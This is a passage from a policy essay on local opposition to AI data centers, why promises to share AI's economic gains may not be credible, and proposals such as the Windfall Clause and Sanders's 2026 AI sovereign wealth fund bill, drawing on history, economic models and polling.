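Complaints about who profits are harder to find, and the clearest examples involve tax breaks. Voters in Perry, Ohio, voted to require developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. That is an objection to subsidizing a rich company, which isn't quite the same as objecting to how much money it makes from AI.

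The difference matters because some of these complaints have cheap remedies. A developer could build its own power plant, recycle its cooling water and promise to cover any rise in local electricity bills. Someone worried about bills might then accept the data center, but someone who thinks a few companies should not control advanced AI would have no reason to. If a town voted on the same project twice, once with those promises and once without, the results would show a lot about how many people belong to each group.

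The machines that rioters spared sometimes make their motives clearer. Hobsbawm describes rioters in Lancashire between 1778 and 1780 who left small spinning machines alone and destroyed those with more than 24 spindles, which were suitable only for factories. They evidently objected to who would own the machines as well as to the machines themselves. Some of the partial bans of 2026 also apply only to large data centers. But larger data centers use more power, water and land, so these bans could reflect objections to the owners or to the data centers themselves. A town that refused OpenAI but accepted an equally large data center owned by a public university would be a much closer parallel.

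The demand for local control more closely fits the idea that people want a say. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. This gives residents power over the building and what it consumes, but no influence over which models run inside it, what those models cost or who may use them.

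### How much was stopped and how much moved

Counting refusals is much easier than measuring how much construction they prevented, and none of these figures shows how much computing power the United States would have had without the opposition. The 300 large projects in Texas are those that could have been delayed, and a delayed project may still go ahead. The local bans are more definite, but each applies only within one town, township or county, so a developer turned away from one place in Ohio can try the next one, or another state.

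Moving still costs developers money. If a developer has ten possible sites and voters close the best two, it builds on the third-best, perhaps a few months late and with a longer power line. If voters close eight, the remaining two may not have enough electricity, and some of the computing power never gets built. Local opposition can therefore seem ineffective for a long time and then suddenly start to matter. Whether that happens in the United States depends on how many places have both spare electricity and willing neighbors. The bans so far cover few places, so I would guess that they have moved more construction than they have stopped.

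Stopping data center construction might also help the companies that opponents dislike, because a shortage raises the value of the computing power those companies already own. A new AI company that needs to rent computers would suffer more from a shortage than Google or Amazon would. Residents who vote against a data center to protect their water supply may not care about this, but people who want AI to be less centralized could make it more centralized by blocking data centers.

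### Whether dependence makes refusal harder

People who object to AI may also have less time than they think. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that refusing AI will become politically harder as people come to depend on it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and he wants governments to remain able to restrain it. As businesses, armies and households rely more on AI, they see more clearly what they would immediately lose if it were restrained. Investors commit large sums on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may also grow attached to AI companions, and AI companies will have more money to spend on lobbying.

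Hobsbawm observed that employers tended to introduce machines in good times, when workers could find other jobs and opposition was weak. By the time hard times returned, employers had recruited new workers to run the machines. The hand workers could still smash the machines, but they could no longer dictate how employers used them. Office workers could likewise miss their best chance to bargain if companies adopt AI while unemployment is low.

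This argument is plausible, but Barnett doesn't measure dependence, and he concedes that job losses and misuse could turn the public against AI. A simple version of the argument also doesn't fit the period between late 2024 and late 2026, when AI became much more widely used and political opposition to it grew.

Dependence also makes some kinds of refusal harder than others. Suppose a country gets $100 billion a year in benefits from the AI it already uses and would get another $20 billion from the next generation. Giving up AI altogether would cost it $120 billion a year, but stopping at the present level would cost only $20 billion. As dependence grows, the first figure rises much faster than the second. Barnett's own proposal takes advantage of this by restricting the training of more powerful models while letting people keep using existing ones. Loudoun County did something comparable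 when it paused applications for new data centers without closing existing ones. Blocking new data centers could also limit the use of existing models, though, because companies may need the extra capacity to serve more users.

Technical progress could be a bigger obstacle than dependence. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which require large, conspicuous buildings, but that running it takes only a few. He also cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. Voters who can block only large data centers could still slow the most ambitious new models, which will probably still need them. They would have much less influence over models that developers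 can train in smaller buildings, and none over copies that people have already downloaded.

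## Why promises to share the gains may not be believed

Public opposition can push AI companies and governments to offer people a share of the gains. Even a sincere offer is hard to believe, because AI could later give those companies and governments more power to break their promise and less reason to keep it. Economists call this a commitment problem.

OpenAI originally limited how much its investors could earn, so that profits above the limit would go to the world if AI came to make up most of the economy. Drago and Laine point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that the company later moved to remove the limit. It may have had good reasons, such as needing to raise more money, but companies could have equally good reasons for breaking future promises.

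### A threat that comes and goes

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European elites gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites did this because they feared revolution and could not prevent one just by promising money.

Workers can't threaten a revolution every year. A war or recession may bring crowds into the streets, but once the crisis passes, they go home and elites no longer have a reason to provide benefits. Workers know this, so they put little value on benefits that elites offer during a crisis. They value the vote more because they can still use it after the crisis ends.

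Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the masses receive 40 and elites 60. If the masses revolt, they take everything but permanently destroy 40% of output, which leaves them with 60 a year. Elites must transfer 20 to match that for one year.

Over ten years, though, a revolt would give the masses 600. Suppose they can threaten one this year and, on average, in one of every ten years after that. Suppose also that elites pay only when threatened. Even if elites handed over their entire income in each of those years, the masses could expect only about 514 over the decade (100 this year and an average of 46 in each of the next nine), so they would do better to revolt. If they had the vote, they could transfer 20 to themselves every year and get the same 600 without fighting. Elites would keep 40 a year instead of losing everything.

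Oddly, elites can keep more power when the threat of revolt is more frequent. If the masses could revolt in half of all years, a transfer of about 36 in each of those years would satisfy them without giving them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had the strongest labor movement in Europe in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state before it got democracy. They published a correction to the formal result in 2018, so the exact point at which promises become believable matters less than the general argument.

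Elites can also take back the vote. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that this can't happen, arguing that people are harder to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties.

### Did fear of revolution bring the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that they misinterpret Grey and make some other errors in presenting their evidence. Politicians also have reason to exaggerate a danger when they want votes for a bill, so it is better to look at what many countries did.

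In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) compared revolutions with changes in voting rights across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Riots and voting reforms within one country may have the same political causes, so for each country they counted only revolutions elsewhere. News of the bloodshed in France and Germany, for example, helped persuade the Danish king to accept a constitution and a wider vote, but Danish politics had not caused the French revolution of 1848.

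In twelve western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere raised the share of people who could vote by just under two percentage points within a year. (Before women could vote, this was the share of adult men.) It also slightly more than doubled the odds of a major voting reform that year, which would raise a 4% chance to about 8%. Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 33 points, but in a model like theirs that is the effect of one more revolution every year indefinitely, and a single uprising would have a much smaller effect.

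*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers a different explanation: part of the elite wanted more people to vote. When few people could vote, British politicians won elections by giving jobs and favors to those whose support was in doubt. The rest of the elite helped pay for these favors and got little from them. A larger electorate made favors too expensive, so politicians had to compete by offering things that benefited everyone, such as sewers and clean water. The urban middle classes badly needed these, because life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones.

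British spending fits this account fairly well. Local governments, which built much of the sanitation, increased their share of public spending from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fall is hard to explain if elites extended the vote mainly to promise money to the poor.

A simpler elite-competition explanation, in which parties extend the vote to win elections, fits the evidence less well. Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. The reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the rural counties where Conservatives were strong. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control its terms.

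Lizzeri and Persico say their explanation is compatible with the threat of revolution. The evidence that threats helped extend the vote is stronger than the evidence that extending it quickly led to redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from about 8% of national output in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but Aidt and Jensen describe the evidence on redistribution across western Europe as "more mixed." People who win a say in how a country shares its gains may therefore wait decades to receive their share.

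### How AI changes the value of revolt

In a year when the masses can revolt, elites must offer them the difference between what a revolt would leave them and what they already have. AI could reduce what a revolt would leave them, because police with better surveillance could make it more destructive for those who take part, and rebels who seized an automated factory might be unable to run it. AI could also reduce what the masses already have by taking away their wages. The table keeps output at 100.

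| Situation | Masses' income | Output lost in a revolt | What a revolt leaves them | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 40% | 60 | 20 |
| Better policing and automation | 40 | 70% | 30 | 0 |
| The same, and AI displaces workers | 10 | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| AI displaces workers before policing improves | 10 | 40% | 60 | 50 |
| AI displaces workers and policing is nearly perfect | 10 | 90% | 10 | 0 |

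Better policing and automation make revolt less attractive to the masses than keeping their existing income, so elites can stop transferring money to them. If AI then cuts that income to 10, the masses have less to lose and elites must transfer 20 again. But the masses end up with only 30, half of what they had with the same transfer before AI, because AI has also made them less likely to gain from a revolt.

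The losses in the table can also represent the risk that a revolt fails. A revolt with a 30% chance of winning all 100 and a 70% chance of winning nothing is worth 30 on average. Growth would increase what a revolt could win. If AI doubled output to 200, a revolt that destroyed 70% of it would leave 60, and people earning 10 would need a transfer of 50 to match that.

China provides some evidence that AI can make resistance harder. Beraja and colleagues, whose work Carvalho cites, found that facial-recognition systems quelled local unrest there and led to further innovation in surveillance. In another study, they found that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. The local governments were not facing revolutions, so the studies don't show that facial recognition could stop one. But a technology that improves as governments buy it could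 gradually move a country toward the bottom row of the table.

People also need to know that others will join them. Ova (2026) argues in *Crisis without Collapse* that this is easier in a city square, where everyone can see the crowd, than on personalized news feeds. A million people could share a grievance without any of them realizing how common it was. The argument is theoretical, and organizers can also use the internet to gather a crowd.

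### When elites no longer need workers or soldiers

Elites share because they need people as well as because they fear them, which was the only motive in the revolt example. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies care about ordinary people because those people earn them money and can affect whether they stay in power. A government that depends on income tax has a financial reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI did those workers' jobs, parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less financial reason to pay for them.

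Carvalho makes a similar argument by comparing advanced AI with feudalism. A feudal lord could treat peasants brutally, but he needed them to grow his food, and needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run the estate. An owner of capable AI and robots might not need anyone. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays its staff and spends the profits on food, clothes and household help, and the government taxes these transactions. If the factory instead made robots that farmed the family's land and cleaned its house, the family would need fewer workers and the government would have little left to tax.

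In Carvalho's account, a government might then lack the money for a basic income. Drago and Laine expect governments to collect plenty of tax from AI companies but have little reason to spend it on people who no longer produce anything. Better tax collection would help with the shortage Carvalho describes, but if Drago and Laine are right, it might only make the government richer and less dependent on its citizens.

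*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from taxes to security and law. Governments need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and AI could replace them while making governments more capable. Drago and Laine note that when weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, only a small elite of charioteers could have them, and this elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. An army of autonomous drones could reverse that change, because its commander would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

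### Workers, voters and rival elites

Elites may keep needing workers for a long time. American workers still received more than half of nonfarm business output in 2026, and Drago and Laine expect people to keep doing some manual work until robots improve. A few workers could even gain leverage. If AI did 95 of the 100 tasks of running a power grid, the technicians who did the other five could still shut it down. But most people are safer when elites need a large part of the population than when they need a few specialists, because the grid's owner could pay those technicians well and give nothing to the clerks AI had replaced.

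People who lose their jobs also keep their legal power to vote, and the Americans who voted to restrict data centers in 2026 did not have to strike or riot. But somebody has to carry out what voters decide, and a leader with loyal AI systems might need fewer officials who could refuse an illegal order. Voters also don't always get, or want, much redistribution. Ova compares countries using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. In 2019 the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, at 0.505 and 0.512. Taxes and benefits lowered it to 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland.

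People with power sometimes share it without being forced to. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed, since the suffragettes never seriously threatened a revolution. They add that women's votes did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the reform cost elites little. Advanced AI might make redistribution cheap for elites too. If output rose from 100 to 1,000, guaranteeing the masses 60 would cost at most 6% of output, and elites might agree out of ordinary decency. Drago and Laine reply that a country that paid for a basic income could fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. That pressure would be much weaker if the basic income cost 6% of output rather than 60%.

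Competition among elites could also help. Business owners who fear being absorbed by AI companies might look for allies among voters, as Britain's urban middle classes supported extending the vote to get better government. But those reformers wanted sewers, which protected rich and poor alike. Carvalho expects the new elites to meet more of their needs privately, including medical research, which would make them less interested in public spending. Still, they could not buy private protection from every danger. Even a rich family would benefit from public work to prevent a pandemic.

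### What oil-rich states do with the money

Governments that rely heavily on oil revenue, which researchers call rentier states, already depend less than others on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other governments come to rely as heavily on taxes from AI companies as rentier states do on oil.

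Some of these states treat their people better than some writers claim. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea was also undemocratic and earned about as much per person from natural resources, but its infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most of its people remained very poor.

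Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s and compared oil-rich and oil-poor countries worldwide. They argue that rulers who face movements trying to overthrow them use welfare to win over the population. Similarly, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion in new spending during the Arab uprisings of 2011.

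Oman therefore shows that a government can share widely without needing much tax from its citizens, but not that it will do so without being threatened. Drago and Laine doubt that threats would work as well against a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots earlier and use drones against an uprising. A ruler who had bought off the public could also return to repression once the danger passed.

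How much a government shares may matter too. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring a large part of an oil windfall can prevent conflict, but transferring a small part can trigger it. It also finds that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively. If AI wealth works the same way, a small dividend could make conflict more likely than no dividend would.

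Norway is the most encouraging case. Its public wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians got it without threatening a revolution. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest and capable officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic avoided this harm.

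The United States and other established democracies resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea in that their citizens will already have votes, parties and courts when advanced AI arrives. But Norway's government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs people to work as soldiers and officials. No country has yet shown that democracy can survive when the government hardly needs its citizens.

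### Whether sharing has to come first

*Position* calls on governments to tax AI before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Carvalho also wants them to act early, partly because nobody yet knows who will win. A business owner who can't tell whether AI will enrich or ruin the company has a selfish reason to support a plan that pays the losers. Once the winners know who they are, they will have more reason to oppose it and more money to spend on lobbying.

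People may not demand much, though, before AI has hurt them. In the revolt example, their bargaining power is greatest when AI has cut their income to 10 but policing hasn't improved, because elites would then have to transfer 50. If policing later became nearly perfect, elites would not have to transfer anything, so workers could lose their bargaining power soon after it peaked.

Anger may also fade by itself. Ova calculates that a chance for revolution lasts roughly four to nine years after a sharp fall in living standards, because people get used to being poorer. For instance, if their sense of loss halves every two years and starts at eight times the level needed to make them revolt, it will reach that level after six years. The range is rough because it depends on estimates from happiness research, but it suggests that people who wait for a better moment to revolt may not get one.

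Passing a law early to share the gains would not be enough, because a later government could repeal it. Nineteenth-century voters could defend their rights partly because employers still needed them in the factories and governments needed them in the army. People who lose that leverage would need something else they could defend, such as assets, or votes that many independent officials and judges are willing to enforce. The sharing therefore has to start while elites still need workers, and it has to give people some lasting power as well as money.

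Nobody knows how soon AI will weaken workers' leverage, but acting early would be sensible even if that takes decades. A plan to give people a percentage of AI profits would cost companies little if those profits turned out to be small. If a government waits until the profits are enormous and workers are unnecessary, the people with power may have no reason to agree to such a plan.

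## Sharing income and ownership

People could receive part of AI's gains as cash, public services, donations from company profits, payments from a public wealth fund, or stock of their own. To change people's minds about AI, a plan would have to last and pay enough to matter to a clerk who has lost a job. Even then, people might like the plan without becoming more willing to accept AI or those who control it.

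### Who pays and who controls the companies

| | Who pays | Who controls the AI companies | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | Present owners | A legislature cuts the payment |
| Public services | Taxpayers | Present owners | A legislature cuts the budget, though closing a hospital usually causes a fight |
| Profit-sharing pledge | Shareholders of the companies that sign | Present owners | A company evades or breaks the pledge |
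| Public wealth fund | Shareholders if the state takes stock, taxpayers if it buys stock | Officials, in proportion to the fund's votes | A legislature redirects the payments or sells the stock |
| Individually held shares | Same as for a fund | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | Citizens sell their shares, or the state confiscates them |

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks plans for sharing income and ownership by how much control they give citizens over machines and companies. A universal basic income, which pays everyone cash, gives citizens little control beyond their votes for politicians. A public wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder, and universal basic capital gives people their own assets. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine citizens holding switches that can shut down valuable equipment, so that people whose labor nobody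 needs could still do something like go on strike. They acknowledge that this could be immensely dangerous.

They also doubt that people need this much control. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor employers don't value highly, so transfers might continue after AI replaces most workers. But those countries still depend on other people's work, so their example is only modest evidence that transfers would continue in a country that doesn't.

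A public fund can survive while its payments shrink. Alaska's Permanent Fund has saved oil money since 1976 and now holds $91 billion, but it paid each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026, down from more than $3,200 in 2022 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). The fund also supports the state budget, so the dividend competes with other spending. A government can also abandon a fund early. According to the Hoover Institution, Congress largely gave up Social Security's original reserve fund within four years and moved toward paying pensions out of current taxes.

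Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as chips and robots will limit growth, and nearly all income will go to its owners. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would then run short of money. They think universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital, is most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

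### A pledge to give away enormous profits

An early plan, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. They would make this promise before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

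For example, suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion at the 1% rate and $464 billion at the 20% rate, or $488 billion in all. That is just under a tenth of its profit, and about $50 for each of the roughly 10 billion people who may then be alive.

The pledge costs little to make early. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that for a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits, the expected cost in 2019 was about $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that directors could therefore sign without breaching their duty to shareholders, just as they can grant stock options that might later become extremely valuable.

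The high threshold is a serious weakness. In the competitive future that Goldstein and Salib describe, each of the four AI companies earns a profit of only about 0.015% of world output, so none would owe anything, no matter how many clerks had lost their jobs.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would find loopholes or refuse to pay, and OpenAI's retreat from its profit cap suggests they might. The researchers accept that a tax might be better overall. But a pledge requires persuading only individual companies, and it can send money to other countries, which most national taxes don't.

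### Sanders's bill

On June 18, 2026, Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would compel AI companies to share ownership through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that developers built AI on humanity's collective knowledge without asking or paying for it.

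American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a center-right policy group, explains how this would work. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the government. Existing shareholders would keep their 100 shares but own only half the company. If the company later issued more shares, it would have to give the government enough to keep the public stake at 50%.

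Under Sanders's proposal, AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a non-AI business could not own the AI company or share directors with it. Google could therefore no longer own the AI business that its advertising profits help to fund.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the public's shares. The president would nominate members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no more than four members could belong to the same party. Besides the chair and vice chair, the commission would have one member each for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety.

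The commission would vote the shares and choose representatives for each company's board. Those representatives would have to promote goals such as worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, even when this cost shareholders money. Shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority. To pass one, it would need another shareholder to vote with it or some shareholders not to vote. Anthropic would be a difficult case because its co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote. The tax applies to every class of stock, so Anthropic might have to create a matching special share for the public. Otherwise the commission could own half the company but have only about a quarter of the votes.

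The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action after June 18, when the Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### What $7 trillion would pay

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value from current share prices, which implies that the companies are together worth about $14 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. That is enough for the more than $1,000 each that Sanders promises, but paying it would leave almost nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

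The fund might struggle to raise $350 billion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so the cash would have to come from dividends. The other shareholders would receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than the about $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

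Even the full payout would be small compared with a large fall in the labor share. US national income, measured as gross domestic income, is roughly $32 trillion a year, so each percentage point that workers lose is worth about $320 billion. The payout would make up for slightly more than one point. A ten-point fall would cost workers $3.2 trillion a year, and replacing that with a 5% payout would take a $64 trillion fund. The fund could grow a lot if AI companies did, but it would have to reach about nine times its size to replace that income.

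A clerk who lost a $40,000 salary would get back less than 3% of it. If the government instead gave the $350 billion only to people who had lost such jobs, it could replace 8.75 million full salaries. Some people would also pay for the fund through their savings. Someone with $20,000 of the affected stock in a retirement account would lose about $10,000 immediately and would need nearly ten years of payments to recover it.

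### Smaller stakes and private accounts

Trump wants the public to have a much smaller stake, which he told reporters would be almost "a partnership with the American public," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Vice President JD Vance would rather change who owns assets or has bargaining power in the first place (predistribution) than send people cash afterward. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports Vance's argument that industrialization led to fascism and communism in Europe because the rich became much richer, not because it caused mass unemployment. His argument greatly simplifies the history, but it shows that some in the White House fear a backlash.

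By late July, the administration had made 30 company investments worth a total of $27 billion, but Schena found little progress toward the national wealth fund Trump proposed in 2025. He also found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. By early July, Altman had suggested that all the leading developers give the government 5% of their stock. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Fortune (2026) noted that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares.

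If the companies in Sanders's estimate gave up 5% of their stock and the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each American would receive about $103 a year. With a 1% stake, the lowest figure industry sources gave Fortune, the payment would be about $21. Sanders told the Associated Press that people who offer 5% may be trying to "buy off the public" (Newsday, 2026).

Altman made a more generous proposal in 2021. According to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026), large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and each adult would receive cash and stock. If companies contributed only newly issued shares and everyone kept them, the public would own about 22% of each company after ten years.

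Amodei thinks the response should depend on how badly AI damages the job market. In a June essay that Roll Call quotes, he wrote that if AI greatly and permanently reduces demand for labor, many people will probably need long-term income support. He suggested that governments could pay for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, and mentioned universal capital accounts as another option. Congress has not enacted any of these plans.

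Countries without leading AI companies have fewer options, because they can't easily take shares in American ones. In *Universal basic capital could deflate Britain's populist bubble*, the Labour politician Liam Byrne (2024) recommended spreading wealth partly to weaken support for the Reform party, though he was discussing wealth in general rather than AI. LabourList (2026) proposed that Britain charge royalties or take equity when companies profit from public data, such as health records. *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence*, published by Lib Dem Voice, proposes a Citizens' Ownership Fund with shares in leading AI companies. If the fund had to buy its shares at the market price, taxpayers would have to pay upfront and would gain only if the investments did well.

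### Which plans people like

Sanders's idea is popular, at least when described briefly. In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about a bill that would make AI companies give half their shares to "a fund owned by the American public." Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 69% supported it when the question attributed it to "a Senator," and 64% when it named Sanders. Each version went to about 850 people, so chance could explain much of the gap. The drop was larger among Republicans, from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

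These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. Respondents had to choose support or opposition, with no "unsure" option. When the same survey asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The stock question also didn't mention the commission or the cost to existing shareholders.

People seem less enthusiastic when they can compare several policies. In another June survey, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could choose any number of seven options. A dividend funded by taxing AI companies and data centers came first, but only 39.9% chose it. Free retraining got 37.3%, and easier access to unemployment benefits got 36.3%.

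Polls disagree about whether people want cash. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that most groups' first choice was a direct payment from a tax on AI profits, though the youngest respondents leaned toward ownership stakes, retraining and safety investment. But Fortune (2026) described a May poll in which workers wanted help navigating the transition rather than "a check to sit it out." Blue Rose Research (2026) likewise concluded that voters want the government to protect them, not to run the industry or hand out checks. The polls offered different alternatives, so people may want both money and help with work.

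The preference for work extends beyond the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% of 1,041 people surveyed in 64 countries preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, while 39% preferred one with guaranteed income. The participants were mostly young, urban internet users, so they don't represent the world's population.

If AI automated many jobs, 57% of survey respondents would choose free public services for their community, and only 10% would choose cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash directly to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Among respondents, 56% distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about an AI fund.

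Some of their answers fit poorly with Sanders's bill. When money is limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need, while a universal dividend gives everyone the same amount. 48% wanted a global fund's council chosen mainly for expertise, 34% preferred elections and 11% wanted governments to appoint the members. Sanders's commission would reserve some seats for experts, but politicians would pick them. But when asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% chose Sanders's main argument, that AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs.

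### Whether sharing would make AI more acceptable

None of these polls shows whether sharing AI's gains makes people more willing to accept AI. In Verasight's larger survey, 41% thought AI was having a positive effect on society. If both halves of the sample had similar views of AI, at least 28% of those who saw the version without Sanders's name must have supported the stock transfer without thinking AI was good for society. They may have wanted compensation for AI while still wanting to stop it.

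Some may have supported taking half of AI companies' stock because they dislike the companies and want to punish them. People might also be suspicious of companies that volunteer a stake. In the same survey, 43% thought that AI companies propose regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they do so mainly to protect the public.

Verasight did not test whether sharing affects acceptance, but it did ask respondents to rate AI companies after the stock question. In those ratings, 27% said the companies did more good than harm, and 37% said the reverse. The ratings can't show whether the prospect of sharing improves people's opinion of the companies, because everyone had seen a version of the proposal and the two versions differed only in whether they named Sanders.

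O'Keefe and colleagues predicted that windfall payments would make people less likely to demand drastic action, because those who kept their standard of living would have less reason to revolt. The British think tank IPPR warned that concern about AI could quickly turn into outright opposition if governments can't show how the technology will improve lives. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither is evidence that a dividend would work.

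### Investment, relocation and falling share prices

American Action Forum argues that Sanders's bill would slow innovation. The effect would depend on how a company pays for its investments. Suppose a company is worth $200 and the public owns half. It raises $20 from new investors to build a data center, but it must give the public enough new shares to keep the public's stake at 50%. The public then gets half the data center's value, although private investors paid for all of it. The data center would have to be worth at least $40 for private shareholders as a group to break even.

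A company could avoid this problem by borrowing or by investing its own profits, because the public already owns half of those profits and would bear half the cost. The bill would therefore most hurt young companies that have little profit and rely on selling new shares. It would also discourage them from growing past $200 million in revenue. The owners of a $4 billion company just below that limit would lose about $2 billion by crossing it. A tax that took a small percentage of stock each year, as Altman proposed in 2021, would remove that sudden loss.

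Companies might move abroad, but the bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters if Americans continued to manage it from the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same. New companies could start elsewhere. Trammell and Ho note, however, that shareholders can collect dividends wherever a company goes, so once the public owns shares, a company gains less by moving than it would under an ordinary tax.

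Sanders also says the public would lose nothing in a crash because it would have paid nothing for the stock. The government would not lose any money it had spent, but people would still lose income they had come to rely on. If the fund's value fell by 60%, the annual payment would eventually drop from $1,030 to about $412.

An AI fund does have one advantage as insurance, because its payments would rise just when people need them if AI companies became extremely profitable by replacing workers. But AI could also replace workers without making its developers rich. In Goldstein and Salib's example, half of the four companies' combined profit would be $200 billion a year. Even if the companies paid out all their profit, each American would receive less than $600 a year. Sanders's bill would also reach owners of AI hardware, but might miss many of the gains that go to insurers and other businesses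 that use AI. A fund with shares in the whole economy would depend less on guessing which companies end up with the profits.

The bill could also fail in court. American Action Forum's *The Era of Fuzzy Boundaries* describes it as most likely an illegal taking of private property. Sanders calls it a tax, and judges would have to decide whether it is one.

### Who would use the public's votes

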